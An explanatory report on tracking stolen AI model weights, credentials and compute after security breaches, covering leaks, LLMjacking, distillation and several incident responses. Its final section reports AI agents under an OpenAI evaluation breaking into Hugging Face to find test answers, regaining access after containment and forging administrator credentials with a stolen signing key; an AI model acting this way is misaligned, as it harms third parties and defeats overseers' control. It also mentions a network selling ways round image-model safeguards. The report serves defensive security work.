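# Tracking and controlling AI model weights and computing power after a security breach

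## What can be taken, and what tracking it would mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the cloud providers that rent computers to them, hold two assets that intruders want: trained models and the machines that run them. After a breach, tracking means finding out what the intruders took, where it is now and who has it, and control means limiting what those people can do with it. This stage gets less attention than prevention. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), sets out how developers could keep intruders away from their models, but planning for the aftermath of a theft is outside its scope.

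### Weights, compute and keys

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, predicts the next fragment of text. The computer turns the incoming text into numbers and combines them, by multiplying and adding, with a very large set of stored numbers called weights. A program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly on an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. The developer then saves the weights in files, and anyone who has those files can copy them and run the model.

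Running a trained model takes compute, meaning chips and machine time, and training one takes far more. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of having a trained model process a thousand tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) at less than half a cent. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, though RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

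Someone who steals a model's weights can run and modify the model without being able to build its successor. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer made the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most advanced models, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", which is true of using the model but overstates what the thief learns.

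Most customers never handle the weights. They send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer has an account, which is used for billing, and a key, a long string of characters sent with each request to link it to the account. Anyone who has the key can send requests as the customer. The provider can cancel the key at any time, which is called revocation, and the key then stops working.

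### Four kinds of loss

A copied weight file is the most serious of the four. The thief can run the model on machines unknown to the owner, who has no account to close and no log to read. Thieves could also remove the model's safeguards, and they would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that a legitimate developer faces, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

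A thief with stolen access to a running model can get the same answers as one who has stolen the weights, but the weights stay where they were. For example, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI accidentally left a key in a public code repository. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of them unreleased. A security firm warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. During those two months, anyone who found the key could have used it to query the models but not to download them, and revoking it would have ended the exposure.

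An intruder may want the computing power more than any model on the machines. Someone who takes over a cloud account can start up processors and run anything on them, including a model stolen elsewhere. A common criminal version is LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense, in which the victim loses control of both access and machine time. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as reporting fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut the intruders off. Chips can also be physically lost or stolen.

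Finally, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers alone, by training another model on them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the practice. MeriTalk reported that the advisory names six China-based companies and dates the activity back to at least late 2024. It is less certain how much ability distillation transfers and how well that ability lasts. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled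 models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Distillation often starts with fraudulent or stolen access, so the two are easy to confuse, but they differ in what remains after the provider revokes access. Someone who only used the model keeps just the answers already received, while a laboratory that trained its own model on those answers also keeps that model.

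### Four tasks after a breach

"Tracking" covers several tasks that can succeed or fail separately. Locating means finding where the stolen asset is or where someone is using it. Accounting means establishing how much is out there and showing that the count is complete. Containment means limiting further copying, use or harm, whether or not the owner recovers anything. Attribution means identifying who took the asset or who is using it now.

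| What the intruder has | Locating | Accounting for | Containing | Attributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copied weight file | Copy by copy, if a copy surfaces | No stock count can show that the list of copies is complete | Takedowns of public copies, pressure on the hardware; no recall | Traces of the break-in; a surfaced copy points to the model's owner, not necessarily to the thief |
| Access to a running model | In the provider's own logs | Requests and charges, where logs are complete | Revocation of keys and accounts | Account, payment and network data, often hidden behind resellers |
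| Machine time or chips | Jobs on the provider's machines; chips at a physical address | Usage records for time, a stock count for chips | Stopping the job; recovering or disabling the chips | As for access; for chips, also sales and shipping papers |
| Abilities copied through answers | No stolen file exists; a suspect model may show a resemblance | Exchanges, but not the ability gained from them | Closing accounts; answers already sent are gone | Account and network data, compared with the suspect's products |

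The rows for access and machine time are the most hopeful because what the intruder uses never leaves the provider's premises. The provider cannot recover the processor hours an intruder has already used, but it can count them and stop further use.

Anthropic had more success attributing distillation campaigns than containing them. It attributed three campaigns by matching network addresses, payment methods and request metadata, in one case tracing accounts to particular researchers. The evidence came from its own logs and, for some campaigns, from industry partners who saw the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic describes resale networks that replace each banned account with a new one, including a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24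 hours.

An owner's chance of tracking stolen weights depends almost entirely on whether the thief lets other people use the model. If the owner can query a suspect model, there are ways to recognise it. Banerjee suggests training the model in advance to react to a secret passphrase, then entering that phrase into the suspect model. But Banerjee doubts that a state would publish stolen weights, given the diplomatic damage if it were found out, or that it could make money selling access in competition with a developer that has more chips. If that is right, the thieves that governments worry about most have good reason to keep the model on private machines, where the owner cannot test it.

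### Why copying changes the problem

If a thief takes a crate of chips from a warehouse, the next stock count comes up short, each missing chip has a serial number, and once the police recover the crate, the thief no longer has the chips. Systems for guarding physical goods rely on these facts, and nuclear accounting is the strictest example.

When a thief copies a model's weights, the owner still has the original file, and the model goes on serving customers. Nothing is missing, so an inventory of the owner's files cannot reveal the theft. Recovering a stolen copy also doesn't show whether others exist. If investigators seize a server and find the weights on it, they learn that at least one copy existed and take that one out of the thief's hands. The file itself doesn't show whether the thief sent another copy elsewhere an hour earlier. Logs on the server might help, if the thief kept them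 and did not alter them.

The same problem arises when a developer releases weights deliberately. Once the weights are available for public download, Bengio and colleagues write, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy that somebody saved or reposted. By contrast, when users can only access a model through a hosted service, its owner can change it for all of them at once.

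If the inventory cannot reveal a theft, the act of copying might, since moving a large file leaves traces in network traffic. How large a trace depends on simple sums. Take a model of one trillion parameters (the weights, counted one by one), stored at one byte each:

- 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (TB)
- 1 TB × 8 bits per byte = 8,000,000,000,000 bits
- at 1 gigabit (1,000,000,000 bits) per second, 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

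These figures are realistic. The published weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, take up 1.5 TB, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Sending them over the same line would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, the one-terabyte file would take 13 minutes. Rounding each weight to half a byte would halve all these times but reduce the model's quality somewhat.

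RAND counted size as an advantage for the defender, reasoning that very large files make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right for a thief in a hurry, because a terabyte leaving a network in one evening is conspicuous if anyone is measuring traffic. A patient thief could spread the same terabyte over 30 days at an average of about 3 megabits per second, which is 0.3% of the capacity of that gigabit line and roughly what one video stream uses. Size therefore gives the defender a chance to notice the copying while it is under way, but no help afterwards, when the file may be on a pocket-sized disk.

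### Why a file's hash is a poor tag

A cryptographic hash resembles a serial number for a file. It is a short value that a public formula computes from every byte of the file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a 64-character value for a file of any size. The same bytes always give the same value, and the formula is designed to make it practically impossible to find two different files that share one. An owner could therefore compute the hash of its weight file, give it to hosting sites without showing them the model, and ask them to compare it with the hash of every file that users upload. A match would identify an exact copy with near certainty.

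Even a small change to a file gives it a completely different hash. SHA-256 turns "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. This is useful for checking that a download arrived intact, but it means that a hash can't be used to follow stolen weights once they have been altered. If a thief changes the last digit of a single weight out of a trillion, the model will give practically the same answers as before, but its file will have an entirely different hash. Saving the weights in another format, rounding them to save space or training the model a little further also changes the hash, even if the thief doesn't intend it.

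Hashing the file in many small blocks helps somewhat, since altering one number then changes only one block's hash, but rounding or further training can change nearly all of them. A matching hash is therefore strong evidence that a file is a copy, but the lack of a match hardly shows that it isn't. To recognise an altered copy, an owner has to measure how similar it is to the original, and any such test can miss real copies or wrongly flag unrelated models. Bengio and colleagues describe work on inferring a model's "heritage", meaning whether someone made it by retraining or distilling another model, and they say that making identifying marks survive modification is an open problem.

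### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues reported "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. This does not rule out thefts that the victim never noticed or kept quiet about. Because copying leaves the original in place, an unnoticed theft is more plausible for weights than for most valuables. The finding also covers only theft, and RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

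A clean record is also not evidence of strong defences. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). That rating suggests the two companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. One incident since the December 2025 cut-off is directly relevant to the statement about theft. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, disclosed in November 2026 that a breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

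## Leaked and stolen models: what their owners did next

Before the Fireworks breach, at least three developers had publicly lost control of a model's weights. Each time, the whole model ended up circulating freely, although only one of the losses began with a break-in. The owners' responses ranged from legal notices to a mild request for credit.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures, launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, intruders got into its GitHub account and other places where it kept code. The company announced the breach and described the loss as proprietary software and source code. The files that soon appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan also included the weights of the new image model.

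NovelAI had built that model by retraining Stable Diffusion, whose weights the company Stability AI had released publicly that August. Hobbyists therefore already had software that could run a very similar model, and the developer of the most popular program soon made it work with the leaked files. Stability AI expelled the developer from its online community, but the program remained available.

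NovelAI could not get the model back. Hobbyists averaged the leaked weights with those of other models and shared the results under new names, often without saying which models they had used. Many of the anime models that circulated over the next year probably descend from the leak, though for most of them the evidence is hearsay. NovelAI stayed in business and released two newer image models in the autumn of 2023.

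### LLaMA, March 2023

The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked without anyone having to break into the company. Meta announced the models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan to a full set of the files, some 219 gigabytes. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

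In its first public response, Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get around the approval process for LLaMA, and that it still thought its way of releasing the model struck the right balance. Later in March it began sending takedown notices, including one to GitHub about llama-dl, a repository (a project's folder of files) with a script that downloaded the weights. Shawn Presser, who developed llama-dl, said that notices had also led to the removal of several repositories for Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers had made by training LLaMA further.

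By then other people were building on the leak. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It contained none of Meta's weights, so a takedown notice for the weights did not apply to it. To respect the licence, the developers of Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, published only the difference between its weights and Meta's. Users had to add this difference to their own copy of LLaMA, and the developers could not check where that copy came from.

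In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising the release as poorly protected. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks beforehand and what it had since done to limit the damage. The letter could do nothing about the leaked copies, and Meta had already lost control over who used the model. Six weeks later the company chose to give up most of its control over the successor, Llama 2, by releasing it for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

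### How a takedown notice works

Meta sent its notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998. A website that stores users' files normally risks being sued when a user posts someone else's copyrighted work, but the act shields the site from damages if, among other conditions, it promptly removes the material once the copyright owner complains. In the notice, the sender must name the work, locate the copy, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and declare under penalty of perjury that they may act for the owner. No judge reviews the notice first. If the user who posted the file objects, the site restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court.

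Whether weights qualify for copyright is disputed, because US law protects the work of human authors and a program sets the weights. A takedown notice can succeed even while that question is unresolved, because a hosting company has little to gain from defending a stranger's upload and few users want to risk a lawsuit with Meta.

The procedure needs a company that stores the file and wants the law's protection. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system used to spread LLaMA, has no such company. Its software cuts a file into small pieces, and everyone downloading the file passes on the pieces they have. A newcomer needs only a short link containing a hash, which the software uses to find other participants and check that the pieces are genuine. Because any change to a file changes its hash, the hash is useless for tracking altered weights but very good for helping strangers obtain exact copies.

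Meta could ask GitHub to remove a page that displayed the link. To stop the sharing, it would have had to record each participant's network address, get a name from the internet provider, and pursue each person in whatever country they lived. A single participant with a complete copy can keep the file available. A copy on a private disk is even harder to reach, because no intermediary stores it and the model's owner does not know whom to contact.

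Speed is a problem too. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the LLaMA files would take just under five hours to download:

- 219 gigabytes × 8 = 1,752 gigabits
- 1,752 gigabits ÷ 0.1 gigabits per second = 17,520 seconds, or about 4.9 hours

Meta sent its notice to GitHub more than two weeks after the link appeared. Even a notice sent on the first evening would have been too late to stop the people who had started downloading that morning.

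### The Mistral model called "miqu", January 2024

On 28 January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral, and speculation about a leak spread within a couple of days. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak, writing that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had shared it with a few customers to get started quickly.

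Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. They stayed up, and other users converted them from the rounded format in which they leaked to one better suited to further training.

Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help an owner show that a model is its own, and if each customer receives a different one, it can also help identify which customer's copy leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used its watermark this way. The watermark did not prevent the copying, and Mistral seems to have decided that a superseded model was not worth a dispute. That decision would have been much harder if the leaked model had been its best current one, or one with abilities that would be dangerous if misused.

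### Claude Code's source code, March 2026

Takedown notices were tested on a larger scale in 2026, over code rather than weights. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on a server. On 31 March, Anthropic published an update to the program that accidentally included a source map, a file that lets engineers turn the compressed program back into readable code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou publicly pointed out the file, and within hours people had copied roughly half a million lines of code to GitHub. Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake caused by human error and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials.

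Anthropic withdrew the faulty update and sent GitHub a takedown notice. GitHub links each repository to its "forks", the copies that other users make of it, and applied the notice to a whole network of about 8,100 repositories. Many were harmless copies of material that Anthropic itself had made public. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic said it had not meant to affect so many repositories, and it withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 forks.

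The notice was quick but at first far too broad, and it didn't stop the code from spreading. Copies remained elsewhere, and developers used AI tools to rewrite the program in other programming languages. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, so an owner has a weaker claim against a rewrite than against a copy.

The damage was limited in a way that a leak of weights would not have been, because the source code did not contain the Claude models. Anyone who ran a copy still needed access to Anthropic's servers or had to connect it to a different model. Anthropic could keep refusing service to unwanted accounts, and each new version made the leaked code a little more out of date.

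### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks sells access to AI models, mostly open ones whose weights anyone may download, and runs training jobs for customers. Both of its known break-ins happened in October 2026, and the fuller account followed in November.

On 6 October, Fireworks AI found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. It began warning customers the next day (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*) and published its first bulletin on 9 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). In the bulletin, the company said that the intruder had reached settings used in evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). The company said at that point that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or model traffic.

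The second break-in came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used it to reach those machines and ran what Fireworks called an "unauthorized workload", meaning a computing job of the intruder's own. This exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal carried, that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the day it happened, 杨 reports, and said it had seen no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

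On 9 November Fireworks published the results of an investigation with Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team. The early-October intruder had also reached account and billing information, as well as secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited number of accounts. Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that resells stolen access to language models. David notes that Fireworks had not said how the group first obtained the internal credentials.

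The first bulletin wasn't necessarily careless, since three days into an investigation "no evidence of access" may mean only that nobody has checked the relevant logs yet. But for a month, a customer relying on the public statements had reason to think its models were untouched. An owner who stores weights with a supplier should probably treat such early statements as provisional and ask which logs the supplier has checked.

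### What Fireworks and its customers did

Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary privileges, closed off network routes and isolated the affected systems. According to 杨, Fireworks also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for certain jobs, and moved some training work to a separate environment with extra protection. The company also notified law enforcement.

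Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to run open models and classify customers' requests to its AI assistant. ua.news' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks told Notion of the unauthorised access on the evening of 2 November. At first the exposed material seemed to be synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted all its files at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and two days later the list of exposed data was final. It included transcripts of conversations with Notion's assistant, from fewer than 1% of workspaces.

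Deleting the files kept the intruders from taking them from Notion in another breach, but it did not recover anything they had already taken. The exposed transcripts could also contain passwords and keys that users had typed into the chat. Deleting a transcript does not cancel a key in it, as ua.news points out, so users had to replace each key at the service that issued it.

The company behind the programming tool Cursor had a longer investigation. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that the company had issued to Fireworks. The intruder used the key to copy records of coding sessions from a shared storage area, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Some records contained working credentials, which gave access to several of Cursor's internal tools.

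TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor's monitoring noticed unusual activity and that the company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. By then the intruder had another credential, which could publish add-ons to Cursor's marketplace. On 29 October they used it to publish a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which tried to give the intruder remote access to users' computers. The copy stayed there from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, though a crucial step would have failed on most machines.

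Cursor took the marketplace offline and rebuilt it, had the attacker's server shut down, and moved its model traffic away from Fireworks. It last saw malicious activity on 1 November. Revoking the first key had been the right step, but it couldn't undo what the intruder had learned while the key worked. Containing a breach like this requires finding everything the stolen material could give access to and closing those routes too. David cautions that more than one intruder may have been involved, since none of the companies has confirmed in its statements that a single intrusion caused all the customers' losses.

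### How far this changes the record of theft

The weights exposed at Fireworks belonged to customers the company has not named. Given what Fireworks sells, the weights were probably from adapted versions of open models rather than a leading developer's most capable system. "Incomplete" could mean a model saved partway through training, which may run well, or a set of files with parts missing, which may not run. Fireworks' findings also concern access to the weights, which does not establish that the intruders copied them and still have them.

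The case shows criminals reaching private weights on a commercial AI platform, apparently while looking for something else, but it is not a documented theft of a finished model. A group that makes its money from reselling access would find keys most useful. If it did copy the weights, they may be unused or for sale, and the customers have no obvious way to find out which.

The older cases also complicate the finding by Bengio and colleagues that no weight theft had been confirmed and publicly documented by December 2025. LLaMA and miqu fit the finding reasonably well, because people with permission to hold the weights apparently passed them on. NovelAI is harder to reconcile with it, because intruders broke in and the weights then appeared online. Bengio and colleagues may have meant only large language models, or they may have excluded NovelAI because the company confirmed the loss of code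 without mentioning weights.

We know about all of these cases because somebody made them public. The people who posted NovelAI's model, LLaMA and miqu wanted others to have them, and Fireworks' customers learned of their losses because Fireworks went looking and told them. Thieves who keep stolen weights to themselves, as Banerjee expects states to do, leave no public copy that an owner could send a notice about. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these five cases about how often such thefts happen or how well an owner would counter them.

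The ride-hailing company Uber, another Fireworks customer, had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks. On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there. Uber's alerts never went off, David reports. According to Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, Uber learned of the problem two days later, when Fireworks contacted it, and established only on 13 October that the intruder had seen its data.

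## Stolen access and hijacked computing power: what cutting it off achieved

The intruder at Uber got in with valid credentials (keys, passwords or tokens), as do most people who steal access to AI models. The model and the chips stay in the provider's data centre, so an intruder's use ends once the provider cancels the credential and someone shuts down any jobs they started on rented processors.

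The owner can therefore end this kind of loss, often within minutes of finding it. The damage depends on how long the owner takes to notice and whether they cancel everything the intruder holds.

### The trade in stolen access

The security firm Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. It described intruders who broke into a server running vulnerable web software, stole credentials for Amazon's cloud and tried to use them to reach Anthropic's Claude models. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) reports that the intruders had a script for testing what each key could do. They also seemed to be using a reverse proxy, which forwards other people's requests to the model without revealing the stolen key to those people. Sysdig took this as a sign that the intruders were selling access, and estimated that such an attack could cost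 a victim more than $46,000 a day.

Losses have since grown. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), a study by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, covers incidents at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. The charges mentioned earlier, of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total, come from this study. These companies had called in Mandiant, presumably after serious losses, so a typical victim probably loses much less.

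The study also describes a division of labour in which one group breaks into companies and another runs what Google calls an LLM Mixer, a service that pools stolen keys and sells subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a mixer named Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Someone who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or roughly $2,000 for each minute the keys worked.

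The reseller Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers on Telegram. Google thinks victims probably caused them by discovering the break-ins and revoking the keys. If so, revoking keys protects the victim and also disrupts the reseller, though only temporarily, since the service recovered between outages.

### Finding and cancelling the credential

Responders first need to find out which credential the intruder is using. Usage logs normally link each request to a key or account, so a sudden rise in requests should lead them to the right one. Noticing the rise in time is the hard part. Unit 42 points out that providers bill at intervals, so a victim may learn of the theft only after heavy use. Some intruders also test a key with requests too small to set off an alert. Shivam (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a case with nearly 200,000 requests in two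 minutes, which is too fast for anybody to read an alert and act on it.

Google recommends spending alerts, budget limits and a cap on requests to each model, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. A cap takes effect before anyone has worked out which key was compromised. Google also advises companies to use separate keys for different models and systems. This makes revocation easier, because cancelling a key that a company uses everywhere would cut off its own products as well as the intruder.

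A company may also not know that some of its keys give access to a model. Truffle Security, a firm that looks for exposed credentials, found 2,863 working Google keys on the public internet, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). Website owners had put them in their pages to embed services such as maps, following older guidance that such keys were safe to share. When someone later switched on Google's Gemini models in the same project, the old keys began to work for Gemini too, without any warning. One user claimed on Reddit that charges from a stolen key had reached $82,314 in two days, on an account that normally cost $180 a month. Google has since begun to block attempts to reach Gemini with leaked keys.

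Next, the victim has to revoke the credential at the company that issued it. menow.fr's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* explains that the old key keeps working until the issuer cancels it. Engineers sometimes wrongly assume that putting a new key into their own software disables the old one.

The leaked xAI key probably stayed valid for nearly two months because GitGuardian, the security firm that found it, at first warned only the employee who had exposed it. When GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team on 30 April, the team asked it to report the leak through the company's bug bounty programme. The public repository containing the key was gone within hours, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Its removal kept new people from finding the key there but did not affect copies that others had already made.

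Google Cloud lets customers name security and billing contacts to receive warnings, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Google Cloud also urges customers to replace permanent keys, where possible, with login methods that don't need them. Programs can then use temporary credentials, which expire even if nobody notices that an intruder has copied them.

### Removing what the intruder added

Revoking the stolen credential may not be enough, because intruders often use it to create others. Mandiant found accounts that intruders had created to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills, according to Help Net Security. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that another intruder used what Google calls a "burn and rotate" strategy, continually creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around limits on requests.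 A responder who deletes such accounts one at a time cannot keep up, so it makes more sense to first find and cancel the account that has permission to create them.

Cancelling a key does not necessarily stop the machines it started, so running jobs need separate attention. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who entered a company's Google Cloud account with a token that a developer had accidentally exposed on GitHub. The intruder switched on an AI service, created an account with editing rights, exported its key and changed the firewall to allow outside access. They then requested a larger allowance of Nvidia processors and ran several large machines at the company's expense. Revoking the exposed token at that point would have left the new account, the machines and the open firewall in place.

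In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on. A company that has never used AI models can therefore get a bill for an intruder's use of them. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a serious security incident.

Some intruders install their own models on a victim's machines. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of doing this in clouds it had already breached. This gave the group the victims' computing power and reduced the risk of outside monitoring. An AI company can look for misuse in the requests sent to its own servers, but it cannot see a model running on a hijacked machine. Only the machine's owner or the cloud provider can notice that job and stop it.

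After shutting the intruder out, the company can work out what happened. Bills show which services the intruder used and how much. Logs can show what the intruder asked for if the company had already turned on detailed logging. The intruders in Sysdig's 2024 case checked the victim's logging settings, probably to avoid leaving a record. Responders also need to save logs and disks before they wipe or rebuild anything.

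### Claude Mythos, April 2026

Outsiders can also reach a model through a contractor's legitimate access. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group had guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

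Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It did not say at that point how it had cut the group off, or whether its monitoring had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. Requests through a contractor's account can look much like the contractor's normal work. But the group could only query the model, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route through the vendor.

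### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Members of a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected keys that Microsoft's customers had exposed online and used them to access image-generating models on Microsoft's cloud. They sold this access with instructions for getting around the safeguards, and buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft discovered the stolen keys in mid-2024, revoked the network's access, and in December sued ten people in Virginia whom it had not yet identified.

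The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, which helped the company gather evidence about who ran the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

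The lawsuit identified some of those responsible, which revoking keys could not have done. It is less clear whether it reduced the trade in stolen access. A Virginia court's judgment is difficult to enforce in Iran, and the resale services that Google described in November 2026 work much as Storm-2139 did.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using online services, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities, and they were looking for answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. It revoked and replaced the credentials involved, rebuilt the affected machines and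 began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The agents had worked over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but its advice to have a suitable model ready before an incident is sensible. OpenAI (2026)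 later admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own network. It found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's online account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had also found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the intruder by comparing their records, which neither held in full. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

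OpenAI needed several attempts to contain the agents on its own network. On 5 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, it found that agents had taken over a software service on the network. It took the service offline, saved its stored data and revoked the agents' credentials. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company had rebuilt the service by 8 July, but agents had already regained internet access. They later obtained a signing key, the secret a system uses to create credentials it will accept. On 19 July, agents running a different model found this key among leftover files and made themselves new administrator credentials. An intruder who holds the signing key can replace revoked credentials, so responders have to replace the key itself.

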